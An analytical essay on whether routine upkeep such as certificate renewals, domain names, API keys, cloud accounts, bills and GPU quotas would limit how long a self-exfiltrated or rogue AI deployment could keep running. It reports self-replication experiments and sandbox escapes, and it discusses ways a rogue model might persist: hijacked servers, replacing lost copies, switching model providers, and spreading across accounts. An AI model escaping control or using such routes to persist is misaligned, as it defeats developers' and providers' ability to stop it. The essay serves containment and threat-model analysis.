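# Routine operational dependencies as a limit on rogue AI persistence

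## What a self-exfiltrated model would need to keep running

Software that answers requests over the internet needs regular maintenance to stay available. The certificate that browsers use to verify a website expires on a fixed date, the domain name lapses unless its holder renews it, and rent for the server is due every month. If nobody attends to these tasks, the service goes down even though its code still works. System administrators treat this work as routine and have automated much of it.

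*Self-exfiltration* is when an AI model copies its own weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, to computers its developer does not control. Much of the writing on this old worry in AI safety concerns the escape. But an escaped model would need the same routine upkeep as any other software, with bills to pay and expiry dates to meet, and no authorised person to deal with them. How hard this would be, and whether anyone could use these needs to stop the model, depends on what has to keep running and on whose computers.

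### The parts of a running model

A model's weights can't run without an *inference server*, a program such as the open-source vLLM that loads them into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) and computes a reply to each request. To act as an agent, the model also needs a *scaffold*, which consists of the program, prompts and stored notes that give it a task, carry out the commands it writes and return the results. All of this takes disk space, and the agent needs a network connection to affect anything beyond its own machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents try to move the weights, inference server, scaffold and prompt to another machine, and counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication similarly, as an agent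 putting its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision.

The parts a model needs to run often sit on different computers. With a commercial model, the weights and the inference server stay in a data centre, while the scaffold may run on a customer's laptop and send the model's commands to a third machine. An agent whose scaffold runs on that laptop has no more access to its own weights than an outside hacker does. "The machine the agent runs on" can therefore mean several machines, each owned and paid for separately.

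The bill depends mostly on the GPUs. Air and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) on a single A100 GPU, which rents for $1–2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. A larger Qwen model, with about 119 gigabytes of weights, needed two H100s, which rent for $5–8 an hour for the pair. The best models that anyone can download are far bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), it barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs and needs at least sixteen of the smaller B200s. The cloud company Hyperstack puts the weights at 1.56 terabytes and describes splitting them across 32 GPUs. At the H100 prices Air and colleagues quote, even sixteen GPUs would cost $40–64 an hour, or roughly $29,000 to $46,000 a month, and B200s are newer and probably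 more expensive. In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), which has the same number of parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). The leading American labs do not publish the sizes of their models, so we can only guess what one would need to run outside its own data centre, but a single GPU seems very unlikely to be enough.

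The weights may also not be the right thing to track. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that the entity with a coherent set of goals may consist of more than weights, and may need a shared memory, a particular context or a group of subagents. On that view, an agent that sends only its weights somewhere new has not clearly escaped. This matters for upkeep because a copy that arrived without its notes would have no record of which accounts it held or when the next payment was due.

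### Escaping, copying and persisting

A *rogue deployment* is a running copy of a model, or an agent built on one, that no authorised person controls. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, the essay that introduced the concept, defines it by the absence of the developer's safety measures, so a model that someone steals and runs in their own data centre also counts. *Persistence* means staying in operation for weeks or months. A model could escape its confinement without copying itself, or make a copy that stops running within a week. Experiments so far show large gaps between escaping, copying and persisting.

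A model has already escaped without copying itself. Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which found and exploited real vulnerabilities and got out of its sandbox (the sealed environment where developers test a model) but transferred no weights. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes more recent incidents in which models under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations on the open internet.

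Copying a model to another machine takes several stages, and Air and colleagues recorded where each attempt stopped. Their agents first had to break into a target machine that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, and then install a working model there. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, transferred the weights in eight and ended with a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of the 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but only six of those copies answered a request. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs. All three were transferring the weights of a Qwen model, because a model that outsiders can reach only through its developer's interface has no access to its own weights. The stages evidently required different skills, and the weakest, getting the copied model to run and answer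 requests, caught up with the others within a year.

The same experiments leave almost all questions about persistence unanswered. In the most striking run, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack without human help. The researchers ended the run while the last copy was still working. They had also set up all four machines themselves with commercial cloud providers, so the model never had to find an account or pay a bill. Air and colleagues write that such a copy has "no external dependencies once the transfer completes". That is correct for the software, since the copy has nothing more to download, but the machine it runs on still belongs to somebody who pays for it and can switch it off.

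Two broader assessments also find that models are better at starting rogue operations than at sustaining them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers RepliBench, the institute's tests of the component skills of self-replication. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to replicate onto the machines and keep their access. AISI cautions that success on these tests does not guarantee success in a real setting, and *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to self-replicate. Those models are now more than a year old. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined newer ones, including the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta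 and OpenAI. It judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust, and it expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. However, METR meant robustness against security and monitoring, and a deployment that evaded both could still stop running because a card payment failed.

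### Four situations

Where the model runs and who pays for the computers determine which dependencies a rogue deployment would face. Four situations differ enough to need separate treatment.

**Rented machines.** A model that has copied its weights out and runs them on GPUs rented from a cloud provider needs an account in some name, a way to pay, and permission to use enough GPUs. By the calculations above, the rent is about a thousand dollars a month for a small model and tens of thousands for one the size of Kimi K3, and it is due whether or not the model is earning anything.

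**Hijacked machines.** The model runs on computers it has broken into, so it needs no account with a provider. Each machine's owner pays for the electricity and connection and handles any renewals, without knowing that the model is using them. The model depends on owners not noticing it and on a supply of machines with large enough GPUs. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers of this kind that are reachable from the internet is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. Their own targets also lacked the defences that a real company would have. However, a new copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median enterprise took ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the 2024 figures they quote. A population of copies might therefore last for a long time by replacing the ones it lost, even if no single copy lasted long.

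**A scaffold-only agent.** The agent copies its scaffold, but no model weights, to a new server and keeps calling a commercial model through an API, the interface by which one program uses another company's service. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, puts the text files that distinguish one such agent from another at about 50 kilobytes, compared with roughly a terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters. Anyone can download the rest of the framework. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself, and overnight it rents a small server with her credentials, installs the framework, copies its files across and starts a second instance. The same process would be worrying if no human were watching or paying.

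Such an agent needs no GPUs and, according to the essay, will probably appear well before models that can exfiltrate their own weights. But it depends on other companies from the start. The hosting company can shut down its server, the model provider can refuse its calls, and a bank or card company can cut off its money. The essay also describes the limits of these measures. An agent can switch to another model provider, cryptocurrency may be hard to freeze, and some hosting is hard to trace. Someone also has to notice the agent first, and from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. If every commercial provider refused its calls, the agent could connect its scaffold to a downloadable model instead, but it would then need GPUs or a host willing to run the model, and it might behave differently with a different model.

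In an **internal rogue deployment**, the model runs without authorisation on its developer's own GPUs, and the developer pays for everything. Redwood Research considers this possibility underrated. A company can catch weights being stolen by limiting how much data leaves its data centre, because the file is so large, but an internal deployment doesn't need to move the weights out. It is easier to end, though, because the developer knows where it is running and can shut down the whole data centre as a last resort. The deployment could use anything from part of someone else's computing allowance to most of the data centre. Redwood Research thinks even ten GPUs for an hour might be enough for a model to look for a more lasting foothold.

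Strictly speaking, only the models on rented and hijacked machines have exfiltrated themselves. The scaffold-only agent's weights stay with the provider, and the internal deployment's weights stay where they were. But all four are rogue deployments, and the question of persistence is the same for each.

### Lapse and revocation

An *upkeep dependency* is anything a running service needs that stops working unless someone renews, pays for, replaces or re-verifies it. A service can lose one through a *lapse*, when nobody renews it but no one is acting against the service, or through a *revocation*, when the company or authority that granted it deliberately takes it back.

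A user who finds the service down may not be able to tell whether access lapsed or was revoked. A lapse usually comes on a date the operator could have known in advance. It happens to honest and dishonest customers alike, and nobody has to know that a rogue model exists. Revocation requires someone to notice the model, work out which account or certificate belongs to it, and decide to act. Some cases are harder to classify. A provider that suspends a customer for an unpaid invoice acts deliberately, but it would treat any customer the same way, so the suspension counts as a lapse. If a provider's automated fraud check closes an account on suspicion, that is a revocation, even if no employee looked at the case.

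Six kinds of dependency account for most of the upkeep of an ordinary online service.

| Dependency | Who grants it | What stops when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate: a signed, expiring file that proves a server's identity | A certificate authority | Browsers and other programs refuse encrypted connections to the server. The machine itself runs on. |
| Domain name | A registrar, under the registry for that ending (such as .com) | DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, no longer leads anyone to the service. Email to that name fails too. |
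| API key: a secret string that ties a program's requests to an account | The online service that the program calls | The service rejects the requests. For a scaffold-only agent, that can mean losing the model. |
| Account | A cloud, model or payment provider, sometimes after a know-your-customer (KYC) identity check | Everything under the account, often at once: machines, keys, stored data |
| Bills | The provider, in return for payment that a bank or card company has to let through | The provider suspends the service and may later delete the data. |
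| Quota: a cap on how much of a resource one account may use | A cloud or model provider | Requests for more machines or more calls. Work already running under the cap normally continues. |

A rogue deployment might not face all six dependencies. Certificates and domain names matter to a service that others have to find and trust, but a model that only makes outgoing connections could run without them. Although accounts have only one row, keys, quotas and billing usually depend on them. Quotas fit the definition least well because they seldom expire on a set date. A deployment reaches its quota when it tries to grow or when the provider lowers the limit.

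A reader could draw two conclusions about rogue AI from that table. One is that upkeep is a skill hurdle. A model would have to track deadlines, keep its records and deal with each problem in time, month after month, and many models would slip. If so, the hurdle gets lower as models improve, and the jump from two working copies with Opus 4 to 29 with Opus 4.6 is a warning about how fast that can happen. The other conclusion is that upkeep is a form of containment, because every row names a company or authority that could refuse the model. This containment depends much less on the model's ability than on whether the company or authority knows whom it is dealing with. A highly competent model on rented machines could lose everything if one account were closed, while a clumsy one on a hijacked server might run for months because the server's owner was doing the upkeep.

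## Certificates, domain names and API keys

These three dependencies cost very little. Several authorities issue certificates for free, a .com name costs roughly ten to twenty dollars a year, and providers charge nothing for an API key once the customer has an account. The operator has to act before each deadline and notice when a renewal fails. The three differ considerably in how easily the organisation that granted them can revoke them, which matters more for containment than their price.

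### How a server gets a certificate

When a browser opens a secure website, the server sends it a certificate. The certificate lists the domain names it covers, a public key and the dates between which it is valid. It carries the signature of a *certificate authority*, an organisation that browser makers trust to issue certificates. The browser checks the signature against its built-in list of authorities, compares the names with the address the user asked for, and compares the dates with its own clock. The server then proves that it holds the private key matching the public key.

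Before signing anything, the authority has to establish that the applicant controls the domain. Operators used to handle this by hand. They generated a request, pasted it into the authority's web page, followed instructions for proving control, and installed the certificate that came back. In informal tests, webmasters often needed one to three hours for a single domain, according to Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*. ACME, the protocol they define, lets a program do the whole job:

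1. The client, usually a program on the operator's server, generates a pair of cryptographic keys and uses them to open an account with the authority. Contact details are optional.
2. The client orders a certificate for one or more domain names.
3. The authority replies with a challenge. It may ask for a particular file on the web server, or for a particular record in the domain's DNS.
4. The client puts the file or record in place, and the authority looks for it.
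5. The client sends a signing request with the public key for the new certificate. The authority signs the certificate, and the client downloads and installs it.

The client then repeats the order on a schedule. Barnes and colleagues point out that every step can typically happen over the internet without a human.

By far the most common kind of certificate is *domain-validated*, meaning the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain but doesn't have to find out who they are. Other kinds involve an identity check. For an individual, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that publicly trusted authorities follow, require a government photo ID. But browsers make the same encrypted connection with a domain-validated certificate, so an AI agent that controlled a domain could get and renew certificates without dealing with anyone who might ask what it was.

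Since June 2026, the same rules have required an authority to repeat the domain check from at least four remote locations, each at least 500 kilometres from the others, because someone who diverts internet traffic near one location is unlikely to manage it near all of them. A site that has lost its domain will fail the next check and lose its certificate too.

### Why certificate lifetimes are shrinking

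In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a public certificate from 398 days to 47, in three steps. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, five abstentions and no votes against. Apple, which proposed the change, voted for it along with Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The ballot also limits how long an authority may rely on an earlier check of domain control.

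| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain check | Renewals a year if each certificate runs to its last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | About 1 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | About 2 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | About 4 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | About 8 |

The main argument for shortening certificate lifetimes is that a certificate is based on the facts on the day it is issued. If the domain later changes hands or the private key leaks, someone could use the certificate to impersonate the site until it expires. A shorter lifetime limits how long that can last. It also lets the whole web move to new cryptography faster if someone finds a weakness in the old. The ballot lists better automation as a side benefit.

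Some authorities are moving ahead of the schedule. The large commercial authority DigiCert will lower its maximum from 199 to 99 days on 1 March 2027. The non-profit Let's Encrypt already issues 90-day certificates by default and offers six-day certificates as an option. It will shorten the default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

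The shorter limit adds considerable work for anyone who renews by hand. Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates and spends an hour on each renewal. Renewals took about 900 hours a year under the 398-day limit and will take about 7,800 under the 47-day limit, which is the work of roughly four full-time employees. Few companies will pay for that when free software can do the job, so the shorter limit pushes them to automate. Let's Encrypt has used this effect on purpose since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that it chose 90 days because that was short enough to strongly encourage automation but long enough for people to manage without it. Let's Encrypt now advises against manual renewal.

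TWCA, one of the authorities that abstained, called the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic" in a statement that Scott Helme reproduces. It warned that sites unable to automate might give up encrypted connections. That could happen to old equipment and neglected sites, but it seems unlikely to happen to an AI agent, since installing a renewal client is a small job compared with the break-ins and model installations that Air and colleagues tested.

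Automation changes the task from remembering a date to checking that a program still works, and shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to do so. Certbot, a widely used ACME client, renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, according to the EFF, the digital-rights group that develops it. If the first attempt fails, the operator has 30 days to fix the problem with a 90-day certificate, 15 days with a 45-day one and three days with a six-day one. Let's Encrypt warns that a script set to renew every 60 days, which works today, will no longer be enough. With 45-day certificates, it would leave the site without a valid certificate for 15 days out of every 60. An agent that set up such a script in 2026 and never checked it again could lose its website in the spring of 2028.

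The schedule therefore does little to stop a capable rogue model. It mostly causes problems for operators who don't automate renewal or don't monitor the automation. Let's Encrypt is also working on a way to prove control of a domain with a DNS record that stays the same between renewals, which would remove another step that can fail.

### When a certificate expires or an authority revokes it

When a site's certificate has expired, browsers usually show a full-page warning that the connection is not private, which the visitor can often click past. Other programs tend to break the connection without offering a choice. On 17 October 2026, a certificate expired at No-IP, a company that sells DNS services. Pingoru's *SSL certificate errors on mail.noip.com* (2026) quotes the company's warning that email programs might show certificate errors or fail to send and receive mail. Webmail kept working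 normally. No-IP was waiting for an outside email provider to help renew the certificate, so even a DNS company did not fully control its own renewal.

A server can also send visitors an expired certificate even though renewal succeeded. Most web servers read the certificate file when they start and keep using the old copy until someone restarts or reloads them. Or an operator may replace the certificate on one machine and forget another. 12happy's *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026) describes both problems after complaints on 30 November that an expired certificate had cut off British Airways' in-flight Wi-Fi. Nobody outside the airline knows the cause, but one person who checked the address found a certificate issued on 25 October and suspected that the server had never loaded its replacement. 12happy sells monitoring, so it has an interest in such stories, but it is right to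 advise checking from outside the network which certificate a server is sending. An agent that read only its own renewal log would miss both problems.

The authority can also revoke a certificate early. It must do so within 24 hours in the most urgent cases, such as when the holder asks in writing, and within five days in others, such as when it finds that it issued the certificate against its own rules. In October 2026, GoDaddy had to revoke 404,607 certificates because details in them did not match its published policy, according to *GoDaddy*, the company's incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla. An outsider had noticed the discrepancy. Ahmed (2026) reported in *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors* that some of the certificates belonged to Gibraltar government websites.

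GoDaddy missed the five-day deadline. By then it had revoked 170,566 certificates, or 42 per cent of those affected, according to its separate report, *GoDaddy*, also on Mozilla Bugzilla. Its staff were still contacting customers by email, text message and phone so that they could replace their certificates before revocation. An authority that had identified one rogue agent's certificate would have no such customers to protect and could act at once. The case does show how reluctant authorities are to take working sites down, even when the rules are clear and they have the plan for mass revocation that the Baseline Requirements demand.

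Even a prompt revocation may have little effect, because the visitor's browser has to learn about it from a separate list or service, and the ballot on shorter lifetimes describes these sources as unreliable and slow. The expiry date is in the certificate itself, and the browser checks it every time. An authority that wanted to cut off a rogue service would therefore do better to refuse the next renewal, and from 2029 the old certificate would expire within 47 days. But the service could apply to another authority, and would need only control of its domain to pass the check.

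### Domain names

To register a domain name, a customer requests it from a *registrar*, a company that sells names. The registrar checks that the name is available with the *registry*, the organisation that keeps the master list of names with that ending. The customer gives contact details and pays, and the registrar adds the name to the registry's list along with the addresses of the servers that will answer DNS queries about it. People can use the name to reach the customer's machine within hours, often within minutes.

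For .com and most other generic endings, a customer can register a domain name for one to ten years. Many pay yearly, and the registrar charges the card on file each time. A name paid for ten years ahead is the least demanding dependency because it needs renewal only once a decade, while a certificate will soon need at least eight renewals a year.

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the DNS, requires registrars to confirm within 15 days that a customer's email address or phone number works. If the customer doesn't respond, the registrar has to suspend the domain name or verify the details by hand. Registrars must also ask customers every year to review their contact details. An AI agent with an email account could pass the email check, because it tests whether someone reads the messages and reveals little about who that is.

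Registrars have to send the holder reminders about a month before a domain name expires, about a week before, and again just afterwards. Some time after the expiry date, the registrar typically disables the name or points it at a page of advertisements, and email to that name no longer arrives. If the holder's contact address uses the same domain, later notices may not reach them. Many registrars let the holder renew at the ordinary price for several weeks after expiry. For the next 30 days, recovering the name costs more, and about five days after that anyone can register it. The new owner receives whatever traffic still goes there, including password reset emails. Security researchers have bought lapsed names that malware was still contacting.

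Either the registrar or the registry can suspend a domain name by telling the registry's servers to stop answering for it. The name then stops working for everybody as stored copies of the old answer expire, generally within a day or two. Suspension is much more effective than revoking a certificate because it doesn't rely on browsers checking a separate list. It also blocks new certificates, since the certificate authority can no longer find the domain. Grounds for suspension include false contact details and court orders. Since 2024, ICANN's contracts have also required registrars and registries to act when they have good evidence that someone is using a name for phishing, malware or botnets.

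Those rules would cover an escaped model that ran a scam from its website. They might not cover one that sold honest translation work, unless it had given false details about its identity, which it presumably would have. In either case, someone would first have to connect the website with the model, and suspending the domain name would leave the machine running.

### API keys

To use an online service from a program, a customer signs in to an account and asks for an API key. The provider generates a long random string and often shows it only once. The customer stores it where the program can read it, and the program sends it with every request. The provider looks up the key's account, checks what the account may do, and adds the request to its bill. Anyone who has the string can send requests in the customer's name, so thieves look for keys.

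Many keys never expire unless the customer sets a date. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, has long-term access keys that work until someone disables them, and temporary ones that expire after minutes or hours. Temporary keys are safer, but a program needs a longer-lasting permission to request the next one. It is good practice to *rotate* a long-term key by creating a second key, moving every program to it, confirming that nothing uses the old one, and then deleting the old one. The usual mistake is to forget a program, which then stops working when the old key is deleted, perhaps months after the person who set it up has left.

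When a key stops working, the service returns an error code for each request. The program's users may see a chat window with no reply, or a page with missing content. They can see much the same thing when the account reaches a spending limit. Customers set these limits, or pay in advance, so that a faulty program can't run up a large bill. Once the money is gone, the provider refuses requests until the customer adds more or the month ends, and a new key from the same account would not help. An agent would have to read the error carefully enough to tell whether the key or the spending limit was the problem, and then have the money or authority to fix it.

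Providers can disable a key in seconds, and some do it automatically. GitHub, a code-sharing site, scans public code for strings that look like keys and reports them to the companies that issued them. Anthropic deactivates its keys when GitHub reports them, while AWS restricts what a leaked key can do and notifies the customer. These systems are meant to protect customers who leak keys by accident, but they would also affect an AI agent. Agents write a lot of code and notes, and one that published a file containing its key could lose access to the model it runs on even if no one suspected it of wrongdoing.

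API keys give providers more control than certificates or domain names do. The provider checks the key on its own computers at every request, so disabling it takes effect at once and the customer cannot ignore it. But other providers do not have to follow that decision, and a customer whose account is in good standing can create a new key.

### Lapses and software faults

Well-run companies sometimes let certificates expire. On 6 December 2018, O2's mobile customers in Britain lost their data connections for most of a day. The network carried about 32 million users, including customers of smaller companies that rented capacity on it, and the outage also stopped the live displays at London bus stops. SoftBank in Japan lost service for more than four hours on the same day. Both companies used network equipment from Ericsson, which said that the main cause was an expired certificate in its software.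 The lapse was unusual because the certificate was inside a supplier's product and would not have appeared in O2's list of renewals.

An expired certificate probably also caused a Microsoft outage on 31 August 2026. Customers could not reach their email, and Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026) also reports problems with Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces an error message about an expired certificate that one administrator received. The message is good evidence that a certificate inside Microsoft had expired, but weaker evidence that this caused the whole outage. Microsoft described a problem with a core authentication configuration, which could mean a certificate or something else. In a follow-up three days later, Born still described the certificate only as a suspected cause (*EX1464935*, 2026). Some customers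 had their service back by 1 September, but Microsoft's status page listed faults on 3 September.

The best-known recent DNS failure was caused by a software fault, not by an expired or withdrawn domain name. On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS lost the DNS record for DynamoDB in its Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. According to Amazon, two copies of the program that updates these records interfered with each other. One was running late and applied an old set of addresses over a newer one, and the other then deleted the old set as out of date. That left the record empty, and engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored it in under three hours, but disruption to other AWS services lasted about 15 hours. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports.

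A software fault also caused Microsoft's next big outage, on 12 November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The outage hit 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*) and lasted just under a day for some customers (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

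These cases became news because they were so large, so we can't use them to estimate how often certificates or domains lapse, but they do suggest what would happen to a rogue deployment after a failure. In each case engineers restored most of the service within about a day, because they could work out what had gone wrong and had the access to fix it. A reminder would have prevented the expiry at O2, but not the failure at AWS, where the automation itself had broken and someone had to understand why. A model with nobody to ask for help would have to be good at both tracking expiry dates and diagnosing failures. If it was, it would usually lose only some hours of service and perhaps some customers when a certificate lapsed, since an operator can replace an expired certificate at any time. An expired domain that someone else has bought is much harder to recover.

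### Which rogue deployments need them

Public certificates and domain names are for servers, the machines that wait for others to contact them. The Baseline Requirements cover only certificates "intended to be used for authenticating servers accessible through the Internet". A *client*, a program that starts the connection, normally needs neither a certificate nor a domain name. To load web pages, send commands and call an API, it needs only a list of trusted authorities and a reasonably accurate clock. The list goes out of date slowly, because the rules let an authority's root certificate last between about 8 and 25 years.

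Connections between a model's internal parts don't need public certificates either. The scaffold can call an inference server on the same machine, or on another machine under the same operator. The operator can sign its own certificates and set them to last for any length of time.

| Situation | Public certificate and domain name | API keys |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Only for a public service | Often one for the cloud provider, none for the model itself |
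| Hijacked machines | None, unless copies find each other through a domain | None for the model itself |
| Scaffold-only agent | Only for a public service | At least one, for the model |
| Internal rogue deployment | None; it may use the developer's internal certificates | Internal credentials that the developer controls |

If a model on rented machines offered a public service, it would do so to earn money. To sell text or software from its own website, it would need a domain, a certificate and a way to take payments. It could instead look for work on a freelance marketplace, which maintains the website and only requires the model to log in. The model would then have no certificate to renew, but its income would depend on an account that the marketplace could close.

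These dependencies matter least on hijacked machines, because the machines' owners handle the renewals. Copies of a model that has spread to several machines may still need a way to find one another. If they used a domain name for that, the registrar or registry could break the link by suspending the name, but each copy would keep running.

The most important key for a scaffold-only agent is its API key for the model. If the agent copied itself and every copy used the same key, the provider could stop them all by disabling that key. Separate keys would not help much if they belonged to the same account, because the provider could suspend the account.

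The engineers who run the legitimate services in a developer's data centre also renew the internal certificates and credentials. A rogue process using a legitimate service's identity would benefit from those renewals for as long as nobody noticed. If the credentials were temporary, the process would have to keep requesting new ones from the developer's systems, and each request would leave a record that the security team could find.

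## Cloud accounts, identity checks, bills and quotas

Certificates, domain names and API keys cost little, but GPUs are expensive, and a company that rents them out takes a risk on every new customer. Someone could sign up with a stolen card, run up a bill of several thousand dollars over a weekend and disappear. Cloud providers therefore check new customers, limit how much they can use at first and suspend the accounts of those who don't pay. These measures were built to prevent fraud and bad debt, but all of them would also apply to an AI model running on rented machines.

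### Opening an account

At AWS, a new customer goes through these steps:

1. The customer enters an email address and chooses a password.
2. The customer gives contact details and accepts the customer agreement.
3. The customer adds a payment method and confirms the billing address.
4. AWS sends a code to the customer's phone, and the customer types it in. There may also be a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs.
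5. The customer chooses a support plan.

A new AWS account usually works within minutes, though activation can take up to 24 hours. AWS is also testing a new sign-up process that lets a limited number of customers use an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login. In that version, AWS may ask for payment details and hold one dollar for three to five days to verify the account and prevent fraud. Google Cloud places a similar hold of up to a dollar and, in some countries, may ask customers to verify a bank account.

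None of these routine steps involves a passport. The email and phone codes, like a registrar's email check, reveal little about who the customer is. The card is stronger evidence of identity, because the bank that issued it usually had to identify the holder. American banks, for example, must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from anyone who opens an account. The cloud provider mostly relies on the bank's check and adds its own judgement about whether the customer is likely to pay.

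That judgement is largely automatic. A fraud-scoring system typically combines signals such as whether the billing address matches the bank's records, and a bad score leads to more questions or a refusal. Providers keep the details secret, so the customer sees only the result, such as an email from AWS asking for more information.

Identity checks can also come after sign-up, which makes them an ongoing dependency. Google may suspend a billing account for suspected fraud at any time, and according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, the owner may then have to submit documents or enter a verification code. A model has no legal identity of its own, so it would have to use an invented name or the name of a person or company. Even if that name got it through sign-up, the model might have to prove months later that it was that customer.

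### Getting permission to use GPUs

A new cloud account normally comes without GPUs. Google's free trial offers $300 of credit over 90 days, but trial customers can't add GPUs to their machines or ask for a higher quota until they upgrade to a paid account. After upgrading, they are still subject to the same quotas as everyone else.

AWS sets a separate quota for each region, measured in *vCPUs*, which are units of ordinary processing power. A server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs uses 192 vCPUs, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. A new account has a quota of zero for the family of machines that includes these servers, and the quota grows as the customer uses the account, according to an answer in *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?*, a thread on AWS's support forum.

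To get a higher quota, the customer files a request and explains what the machines are for. According to AWS's *GPU instance quota assistant*, approval typically takes 15 minutes to 48 hours. AWS often approves small increases automatically, while its support staff look more closely at large ones. In *Quota increase appeal*, a forum reply explained this to Rebelo, a customer who wanted a machine for 3D modelling and had been refused, and advised giving a clear justification.

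Google sets a quota for each GPU model in each region and gives new accounts a second, worldwide cap on GPUs of all kinds. A customer has to raise both, which can stop even very small users. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a customer who wanted a single GPU to train a Korean text-to-speech model reported a worldwide cap of zero. The form allowed only a new value "between 0 and 0", and a request from the command line also failed. The customer expected to spend about $35 to $140 a month. Nothing in the post suggests that Google had a particular reason to distrust this project, but a new account has no payment history to count in its favour.

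Newer GPUs are even harder to get. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* lists no standard quota for H200s or B200s, only quotas for customers who commit to a contract and for *preemptible* machines, which are cheaper but which Google can take back at short notice. A model could use preemptible machines, but it would have to save its work constantly and be ready to restart elsewhere.

A quota doesn't guarantee a machine, because the provider may have none free. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026 that rental GPUs of every type had sold out for customers without contracts, and that customers with contracts were keeping them despite rising prices. In such a market, a customer who lost a server over a missed payment might find it rented to someone else by the time they paid.

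Quotas would mainly slow down a rogue deployment that tried to grow. Ten B200 servers in one region would need a quota of 1,920 vCPUs, and an AWS employee would probably read that request and might ask what the customer does. To keep growing, the copies would have to give a believable answer each time or spread over many accounts, each with its own payment card and identity checks.

### From a failed payment to deleted data

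Large providers usually let customers pay after they use the machines, but don't necessarily wait until the end of the month to charge them. Google charges many customers whenever their costs reach a set threshold, and again on the first day of the next month for whatever is left. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* gives the example of a customer with a €500 threshold and €1,675 of costs, who pays €500 three times and then €175. An eight-GPU server from Google costs roughly $88 an hour at the list price, so with a $500 threshold, Google would charge the card about every six hours. The bank would see four large payments a day to the same company, and any of them could trigger the bank's fraud checks.

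Payments can fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired card or a bill that exceeds the card's limit. Microsoft lists overdue bills, credit card limits and exhausted free credit among the reasons a subscription to Azure, its cloud service, can be disabled. The three largest providers respond in similar ways, but on different timescales.

| Provider | What stops | How the service comes back | When the provider deletes the data |
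|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The account and its services | Within minutes of full payment by card, though it can take 24 hours | After the account closes for good. It closes 30 days after the suspension, and the closure becomes permanent 60 days later. |
| Google Cloud | Every service in every project on the billing account | After payment, but the customer may have to restart some services by hand | After "a protracted period" without a valid billing account |
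| Microsoft Azure | Virtual machines; storage becomes read-only | Up to 24 hours after payment | 90 days after the service ends |

The AWS periods are for suspended accounts. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* gives slightly more generous terms for closed accounts, with 90 days after closure to sign in and pay. The description of a disabled Azure subscription comes from Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, and the 90-day period comes from Microsoft's *Resolve a past-due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*, which covers Azure's service in China. When Google suspends customers for breaking its rules, it stops their machines at once but marks their projects for deletion only after nine months, which leaves them time to appeal.

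These grace periods suit people, who can read the email, enter a new card number and perhaps have everything running again the same afternoon. A model whose only copy ran on the suspended server couldn't do this, because it would have stopped with the server. To survive a suspension, it would need a second copy under a different account or a person willing to pay. Otherwise, it would have to prepare in advance, for example by making sure the account had a backup card, which Google lets any customer register.

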